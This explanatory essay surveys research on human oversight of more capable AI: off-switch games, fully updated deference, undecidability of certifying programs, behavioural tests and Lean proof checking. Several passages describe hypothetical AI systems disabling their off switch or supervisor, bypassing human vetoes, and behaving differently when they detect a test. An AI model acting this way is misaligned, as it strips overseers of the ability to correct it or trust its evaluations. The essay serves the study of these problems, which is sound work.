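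The robot gains from waiting for the human's decision because that decision carries information about U. It would gain nothing from a switch that trips at random, which is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. If the robot is already certain what U is, waiting doesn't help, and it makes things worse if the human might press the switch by mistake.

Small changes to the game can remove the incentive to wait. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows this for games with several rounds, irrational humans, and feedback that lowers the robot's payoff. For example, if the bad outcome has a probability of 0.001, acting is worth 0.979 and a perfect judge raises that to 0.999, so a robot that loses more than 0.02 by stopping to ask does better if it doesn't ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI system might not value learning, or might not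 be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

The robot must also have no separate reward of its own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests a simulated agent that earns one reward for itself and another for care, under a supervisor who can interrupt it. By the paper's calculation, the agent does better by switching the supervisor off when the reward for care falls below about 0.82 times its own reward. In the simulation, agents with a large enough reward of their own often switched the supervisor off.

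### What an erring judge is worth

The value of a veto depends on which mistakes the judge makes. The table uses the same action as before, worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| Who decides | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, the machine always acts | 100% | 100% | 0.90 − 2.00 = −1.10 |
| No judge, the machine never acts | 0% | 0% | 0 |
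| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Fairly accurate judge | 80% | 20% | 0.72 − 0.40 = +0.32 |
| Poor judge | 60% | 40% | 0.54 − 0.80 = −0.26 |
| Fairly accurate judge, fooled by every bad action | 80% | 100% | 0.72 − 2.00 = −1.28 |

The poor judge is right more often than wrong about both good and bad actions, yet people would do better to leave the machine off. Bad actions do so much harm here that a judge is worth having only if they let good actions through at least 2.2 times as often as bad ones. The ratio is 4 for the fairly accurate judge and 1.5 for the poor one.

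If the machine gets every bad action past the fairly accurate judge, the result is worse than having no judge, because the judge still stops a fifth of the good actions. The veto is already worthless once 36% of bad actions pass, since the average value then falls to zero. A machine that can search for proposals that a fixed judge accepts may well reach that figure.

A judge can also be too inaccurate to improve a machine that is already fairly safe. If only 1% of actions are bad, acting unchecked is worth 0.79, and the fairly accurate judge lowers this to about 0.75 by refusing many good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

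Their paper also works out when a robot should wait for a human who errs. The human approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ²S − |μ|C.

S is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises as U rises, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's interventions are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. The robot gains more from waiting for approval when it is uncertain about U, and a confident robot should not wait if the human is erratic.

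This formula assumes that the judge almost never approves a very harmful action. With β = 1, the human approves a +1 action 73% of the time but a −20 action only about twice in a billion. People may do far worse when the harm is hard to see. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the bell curve and the pattern of errors, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

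Designers should not simply make the robot very uncertain, because a robot with no information about the human's preferences has no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Obeying imperfect people

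A human who gives orders has more influence than one who only says yes or no. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who gives a robot an order in each round, which the robot may ignore. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far, then does what seems best according to that estimate.

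If the robot's model of the human is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order, and strictly better if the human ever errs. Any single order may be a mistake, but the robot can learn a lot about what the human wants from a hundred of them. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best choice. The more mistakes the human made, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, though it also learned more slowly. So a robot that always obeys cannot do better than the human's orders, and a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying, which means the human no longer makes the final decision.

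The advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. Simulated robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. A self-driving car whose model left out motion sickness, for example, would treat a passenger's repeated requests to slow down as mistakes. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

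Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and records whether its own method, given only that round's order, would have chosen the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the orders, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is wrong and that it should keep obeying. This helped the robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. The researchers recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

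### Fully updated deference

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the robot learn a person's tastes from comparisons, such as which of two risottos they prefer, when the person can't always tell similar options apart. They confirmed that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values. But learning reduces that uncertainty, which leads to Yudkowsky's objection, known as fully updated deference: a machine that has learned all it can about human values has no further reason to defer, even if what it has learned is wrong.

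*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, explains the objection with the example of a machine that is meant to learn what people want but has a faulty rule for learning it. The rule leads it to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and it is unsure only about the colour. It starts with blue, and a horrified programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine can infer that blue was probably wrong. It might even do better by its own standard if it let people switch it off, since they would at least use the right colour.

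Suppose a machine would score 100 for making paperclips in people's favourite colour and 0 for the wrong colour, and has narrowed the choice to two equally likely colours. Guessing would score 50 on average, so if people would achieve 60 by the same standard after switching the machine off, it should let them do so rather than guess. But it could instead stop them from switching it off, find out which colour they prefer, and score 100. The machine needs to know their preference, but it can get that information without giving them a veto.

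Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. They wrote that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that a machine's deference depends on both how uncertain it is and where it can get information.

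Yudkowsky adds that the machine need not be certain to stop investigating; it stops when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to protect itself from the start. In the earlier example, a machine that has concluded that its action is good expects 1 from acting and 0.8 from asking the fairly accurate judge. Bypassing the judge benefits people if the machine is right, but they lose their veto when they need it most if the machine is wrong.

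*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports Russell's reply that a machine could become certain of such terrible values only if its programmers had ruled out all others in advance. A machine that starts with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Even if it ended up with slightly wrong values, people might get 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

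He also questioned the plan of refusing shutdown to learn more. He saw no problem if the machine only watches and this is guaranteed to be harmless. But if watching might do harm, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine cannot be sure that people would allow it to continue, so it has a reason to ask them.

Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But he thought that every rule anyone could currently state would settle on values so far from the real ones that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about. People would need to switch the machine off only if its rule were faulty, and in that case it would not let them repair it. The blog post suggests that the disagreement is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

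Russell's figure of 99.9% measures how good the outcome is, not how accurately the machine describes human values. A description that leaves out one important thing might be almost complete and still lead to a terrible outcome. Even if the right values are among the possibilities the machine considers, it must also interpret people's behaviour correctly. If it takes a gambler's losses as evidence of what the gambler wants, watching for longer will only make it more confident in that mistake.

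A robot can misread people even in a simple task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point the person can put a block on the side or on top. The shape they want requires the side, while the other shape allows either. If the robot assumes that the person makes any useful move, a block on the side only doubles the odds of the right shape. If the robot began with a 25% belief in that shape, it moves to 40% and completes the wrong one. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person has no move that can stop it.

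They solve this by having the robot treat the move as a deliberate message. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made this clear by placing the block on top, so the robot infers from a block on the side that the person wants the first shape. In games where each goal has an action that can identify it this way, the person can correct the robot whatever it believed at first. This supports Russell's hope that better inference can keep a machine correctable, but only for goals that the robot already considers possible.

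### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely for a person judging a more capable system. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell as a co-author, dropped that assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI assistant knows whether its code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

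| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the pair can get (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best policy sometimes bypasses the person, even though the assistant completely shares the person's goals and the person makes no errors of reasoning.

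The paper proves that an assistant never needs to wait for the human's decision if it knows everything the human knows. This gives fully updated deference a precise form, since a machine that has learned the human's preferences as well as the facts gains nothing from the human's decision. The paper also proves that the assistant can always wait without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows. The same holds if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, though a person may not be able to take it all in.

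Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking. When it does ask, the person can then infer that the code is of the other type, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. People who want both the best results and the final say may therefore have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

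### Making the machine wait

Another approach is to make deference a goal in itself. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that programming errors can remove an uncertain machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience would rest on weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that one small, verified part of the program works correctly.

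*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine five separate scores that reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The weights ensure that usefulness can never outweigh a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game such a machine always waits, even for a human who makes mistakes and knows less than it does. It would still wait after learning all it could about human values, because its reason for waiting does not depend on uncertainty.

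That preserves the veto but does not make it worth having. Nayebi also proves that a machine can accept correction perfectly and still do harm on average. A machine that always waited for the poor judge in the table would do so. The proof that people do not lose on average assumes a vigilant human, meaning one who switches the machine off whenever the action's expected value, given what the human can observe, is lower than the value of switching off. It also assumes that switching off does no harm on average.

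A vigilant version of the poor judge would refuse everything. Even the actions that look good to this judge are worth about −0.45 on average, because 7% of them are bad. Refusing them all raises the average value from −0.26 to 0, which meets the guarantee but makes the machine useless. The judge also has to know how often bad actions look good, and that can change as the machine improves. The score for truthfulness offers limited protection, because it penalizes false statements but not silence about a flaw the judge has missed.

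## Computability theorems about certifying an arbitrary program

No method can inspect every possible program before it runs and determine whether it will ever do harm. Checking a machine's program once in this way would be better than approving its actions one at a time, because a judge can make a mistake on any of them. The reason no such method exists goes back to a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936, which several recent papers apply to AI.

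### From judging harm to the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. If a program H always got this right, someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about G. Therefore no program can always get this right.

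Anyone with a perfect judge of harm could use it to solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who decides from the code alone whether a program may run, where the only harm is opening a certain safe. To find out whether some program M stops on an input w, write a new program that

1. runs M on w in isolation, so that nothing M does has any outside effect;
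2. opens the safe if M stops.

The new program opens the safe if and only if M stops on w. A gatekeeper who could always tell whether a program would open the safe could therefore always tell whether M stops on w, which is impossible.

A program can be short and easy to read but still hard to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks every even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem, is that no such number exists. Certifying that the program will never open the safe therefore requires proving the conjecture.

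Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the standard proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose that a program that runs forever without answering lacks the property. Given any program q that has it, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on w, so a perfect test for the property would also solve the halting problem. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

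These theorems apply to every judge that is a program, however fast or intelligent. They also apply to people if a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning. A superintelligence might be unable to certify the Goldbach program, even though a schoolchild could write it. So the theorems are no reason to think a weaker judge is worse than a stronger one.

These theorems also don't prevent a judge from certifying a particular program. Anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" is safe. The lack of a general test for a property does not show that nothing has it. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude from undecidability that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable, and propose letting diverse AI agents counterbalance one another.

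A judge can confirm harm more easily than safety. Seeing a program open a safe it must keep shut proves a violation, but watching it leave the safe shut for a thousand steps does not prove that it always will. Pérez-Acle proves that for some requirements, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. One is confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Reports that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may still be writing it.

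Evidence can confirm that a program meets a requirement about its visible behaviour only if some finite record is enough to settle the question. "Publish a signed approval before doing anything else" can be confirmed this way, because nothing the program does later can undo it, but "never leak a secret" cannot, because the program could still leak one after the record ends. A judge who writes the requirements can choose more that a finite record can confirm.

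### Limits on time and memory

Real computers have finite memory, so a judge could in principle answer every question about them. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states. If it has not opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has started repeating itself and will never open it. But even for 300 bits, this is about 2 × 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

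A weaker judge does have a disadvantage here. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must use roughly m bits or more. If it used much less, one of those programs could contain a copy of the checker, run it on the program's own code, and open the safe exactly when the checker approves. A system with more memory than its judge may therefore be able to predict the judge's verdict and act against it.

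A similar result holds when every program may run for at most T steps. A judge can check any such program by running it in a sealed environment for T steps. No judge that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can again run the judge on itself and do the opposite of what the judge predicts. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran each program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

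Random programs were much easier to judge. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. Hard cases may therefore be rare among programs that nobody designed to deceive the judge. But a capable AI system's proposals are not a random sample, especially if training has rewarded it for getting them approved.

### Judging without reproducing the system

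Algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program for a given behaviour, seems to be another obstacle for a simple judge. Suppose a judge accepts only the exact answer the system would give. The judge and a short loop that tries every possible answer until one is accepted would together form a program that reproduces the system's behaviour. So the judge cannot be much simpler than that behaviour. If the shortest program for the behaviour has a trillion bits, the judge needs at least about a trillion bits too.

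But a judge rarely needs to know exactly what the system would do. For example, a ten-line program can check the output of a sorting program of any length by confirming that no item is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains the same items as the input.

Sorting is simple behaviour, even when a long program does it, because each list has only one correct order. Suppose instead that a huge neural network chooses a school's timetable from many possible ones, using thousands of preferences learned from past years. No short program would make the same choices, but a short program can check that no teacher, class or room has two lessons at once. The judge can be simple because the rule against clashes is simple, however complex the system's choice among acceptable timetables is.

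A judge needs the criterion of acceptability, not a copy of the system. A program that checks English spelling must contain a list of words or have access to one. With access to a list, the program itself can be short, but the program and the list together cannot be shorter than the shortest description of which spellings are correct. When "acceptable" means acceptable to people, the shortest description of the criterion may be extremely long, so a twenty-line program with no access to people's preferences probably cannot judge even a simple system by human values. A person already has part of the criterion, since people can often tell whether they like an outcome once they understand it. A person may therefore be able to judge an AI system far more complicated than a human mind.

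Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a judge that filters an AI model's outputs, replacing any it rejects with a default it accepts. The combined system always meets the judge's standard, regardless of the model's internals, as long as the model and the judge both finish running. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the judge examines each finished output instead of predicting all future ones. The original problem returns if the output is itself a program, or a plan whose effects the judge has to predict. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge's standard the main practical difficulty.

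### What Chaitin's theorem rules out

Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on what any fixed set of axioms and rules can prove about algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols. If the rules prove only true statements, there is some number n such that they cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than n bits, even though all but finitely many strings are that complex.

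Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a version of the proof. It involves a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string x needs a program of more than n bits, and then prints x. Only n changes between versions of this program, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the whole program has about 10,015 bits. If it found such a proof, a program of about 10,015 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than 20,000. That is a contradiction, so the program never finds one.

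A judge that reasons from a short list of axioms therefore cannot prove that a system's behaviour is extremely complex, but it may still be able to prove that the behaviour is safe. The timetable checker, for example, does not need a measure of the neural network's complexity.

Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws the much broader conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any filter on an AI system. This does not follow from the proof. The proof shows that the filter cannot prove that no program of n bits or fewer prints a certain forbidden prompt. The filter can still recognize that the prompt is forbidden. The search in the proof goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can identify them. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, and that filter lets no harmful prompts through.

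Pérez-Acle proves a related result that does concern safety, namely that every sound rulebook of n bits fails to certify some safe program of about n bits. The program searches for evidence that would make the rulebook certify it, and takes the unsafe action, opening a safe, if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't certify this program, because the program would then find the evidence and open the safe. The search therefore goes on forever and the safe stays shut. Adding the program to the rulebook creates a new rulebook that fails to certify a different safe program.

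This is a false refusal, not a false acceptance. A short rulebook can still certify complicated programs. For example, the one-line rule "Accept any program that has no instruction for opening the safe" certifies safe programs of every length.

### Supervisors that are themselves AI systems

A judge may have to certify a system that rewrites its own program. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rewriting rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof also assumes that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after rewriting. Under these assumptions, Rice's theorem implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether the rule will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

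Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a system as permanently safe unless it has stopped changing what it computes. But this does not hold for every system. A program that rewrites itself each day to print one more digit of pi never stops changing what it computes, yet it is easy to prove that it will never do anything unsafe.

The paper also argues that supervision by further AI systems cannot solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system sees only part of the system's behaviour, and the system can misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to see everything must be a general AI system that modifies itself, so no method can certify that it will remain reliable. A third AI could supervise the second, but however many supervisors people add, the last one remains uncertified.

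The theorem behind this argument assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, so it does not cover a supervisor whose program stays the same. People can prove that a small, fixed program does its job. The argument also requires a strong supervisor to be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. It treats such a supervisor as a general AI, even though ordinary programming languages are also Turing-complete.

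The claim about weak supervisors assumes that they only observe how the system behaves on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that reads the code can sometimes establish a fact about all inputs, for example that the program has no instruction for opening the safe. The regress can therefore end with a fixed checker that people have proved correct, if the systems below it produce something it can check. Otherwise, only experiments can show how reliable a chain of AI supervisors is.

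### When the judge sees only behaviour

A judge who cannot make sense of a system's code has to rely on tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests may fail to separate an aligned system from a misaligned one under three assumptions:

1. The judge sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A system may respond to signs that it is under test.
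3. Two possible systems behave identically in the tested situations and differently in others.

No test confined to those situations can then tell the two systems apart. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Unlike the halting problem, it would limit even a judge with unlimited computing power, because the judge would still lack the information needed to distinguish the systems.

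A simulation shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid without falling into lava. In all the test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but in real use they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
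|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated real use. It did this perfectly on new questions. When the instructions were reworded with the same meaning, it printed the right label only 15.9% of the time, and two-thirds of its answers contained neither label. Ordinary training can therefore make a model behave differently during tests, but this model had mostly learned to respond to the exact wording. The experiment does not show how often models learn such behaviour when nobody is trying to teach it.

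A judge can reduce the problem by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. Let I be the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the system's observations carry about whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro shows that if tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. With I = 0, each behaviour has the same probability in both, but a finite number of tests can still miss a rare failure.

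### Accepting fewer programs

A judge can be useful without giving the right verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle shows that it needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may omit other safe programs. The Linux operating system uses this approach for eBPF programs, which extend its core. A verifier accepts only those it can prove safe.

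The drawback is that the judge refuses some good programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small simulated machines, using a rule that accepted a machine only if no part of it could open the safe. The rule never accepted an unsafe machine, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A refusal does less harm if the AI system can do the same job in a way that is easier to check, for example by replacing a loop that might run forever with one that stops after a million rounds.

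The judge can also require every program to come with a proof that it is safe. The system then has to find the proof, and the judge only has to run a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step follows from the rules. A more capable system may find more proofs, so its advantage over the judge helps here. The judge would refuse the Goldbach program until someone proved the conjecture. The proof also has to show that the program meets an exact specification, so even a valid proof doesn't protect against harm if the specification is wrong.

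Melo and colleagues suggest a different restriction, building AI systems that always stop. A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation. If the input has L bits, a judge could in principle test all 2^L possible inputs. An AI agent that runs such a network repeatedly might never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest building larger systems from parts and operations already proved safe.

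Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing that a system stops makes its alignment possible to check, but does not make the check quick or the system aligned. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs. Some networks can be verified without checking every input, but Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that verifying even simple properties of one common kind of network is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP). This is a worst-case result, and some restricted systems are easy to verify.

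Knowing that a program always stops is not enough to certify it if the number of possible inputs is infinite. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n, runs a program M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but it returns 0 for every n only if M never stops. A judge who could always confirm that such programs return only 0 could solve the halting problem. Limiting the length of the input removes this difficulty, but the judge may still have far too many inputs to check.

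A judge could instead accept a small probability of error. Pérez-Acle proves that letting the judge flip coins does not avoid the halting problem. If such a judge were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, an ordinary program could always be right by calculating which answer the judge was more likely to give. But a judge may be able to keep the total risk low without being right about every program.

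*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects the changes an AI system proposes to itself. Over all steps, the probabilities of accepting a dangerous change must have a finite sum, and the probabilities of accepting a useful change must have an infinite sum so that the system keeps improving. The paper proves that a gate can meet both conditions in some settings but not in others.

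Like any judge with a constant error rate, a gate that accepts one dangerous change in 1,000 will almost certainly let one through if the system keeps proposing them. If the system instead proposes one dangerous change per step and the gate accepts the one at step n with probability 1/(1,000n²), the chance that it ever accepts one is less than 0.17%. But a gate that keeps getting stricter may also refuse useful changes more often. If the system proposes one useful change per step and the gate accepts the one at step n with probability 1/n, the probabilities still add up to infinity, but the gate accepts on average only about seven of the first thousand useful changes and 14 of the first million.

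Such a gate meets both conditions but is still nearly useless. A useful gate's error rates must also hold for changes that the system chooses with knowledge of the gate.

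## Proof checkers that judge mathematics written by AI

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs, no author can get an invalid proof accepted, however clever the author is or however well they know the checker. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and checkers accepted some of the proofs before any person understood them. No other simple method of judging a more capable system has worked as well.

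### How Lean checks a proof

The AI companies wrote most of their checkable proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, which was introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). It is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026).

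A piece of mathematics in Lean begins with definitions, which fix the exact meaning of each term. Then comes a formal statement of the theorem, and then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof against the statement. This tiny theorem is a variant of an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap_parts (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
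```

The first line is the statement that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. A and B can be any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h stands for a given proof of "A and B". By definition, a proof of "A and B" is a pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B, in that order. The second line proves the theorem by swapping the two parts of h. Without the swap, Lean would reject the proof, because a proof of A would be where the statement requires a proof of B.

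Long proofs work the same way. The author may find the steps with search programs, an AI system or guesses, and nobody has to trust any of these, because the kernel checks the finished proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, consider this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

Checking a proof with the kernel requires no insight, but it may require a lot of computing power. The AI company Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it. His computer soon ran out of memory, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Lean blog, Xena. He could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

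### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena reports that the three withdrawn ones did not.

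That is what one would expect if the checker filters out errors, but it is weak evidence that it does. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would more likely than not have landed in one of those. The wider record is stronger evidence. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by 20 November no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had been retracted. The best reason for confidence is still how the checker works. In a fully formalized proof, a sign error leaves a step that doesn't follow, and the kernel rejects that step.

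One of the October manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. It came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Though his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving this conjecture for as long as he had known her, she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. A referee in her position would have had to withhold judgement, but Lean's kernel could still check the proof because the check doesn't require understanding the idea behind it.

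On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both add up products of one number from each row and each column, but the determinant puts a minus sign in front of half of the products.

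Oddly, the minus signs make the determinant easier to calculate than the permanent. The determinant takes only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Anthropic's model proved that the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant c. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, since n^k is only exp(k log n). OpenAI's proof gives 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method needs, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

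Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with Lean versions, which Aaronson thinks certify them well beyond what a mathematical journal normally demands. Testing could not have established the theorem, because it covers every possible way of combining additions and multiplications. Safety claims often cover every possible case too. A weak judge can confirm a claim about infinitely many cases if the system can find a proof and write out every step.

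### Reading the statement

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, this shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean cannot determine whether that statement is the intended one.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since Lean's kernel would reject every attempted proof and the author would look for the reason.

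An error that makes a formal statement too weak is worse than one that makes it too strong. People notice that a statement is too strong when nobody can prove it, but one that is too weak passes easily. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval with both its endpoints) attains its maximum, meaning that there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. Someone who swaps "there is" and "for every" might write instead that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high. That is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

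The main result of paper 194 in OpenAI's October release is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls impressive in itself. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. The kernel checked the code correctly in all of these cases, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the paper's main result would have been wrong.

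A person who knows Lean can spot the slip in the Fermat example at a glance, but other statements are far longer. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a superfluous entry, which would have left the theorem true.

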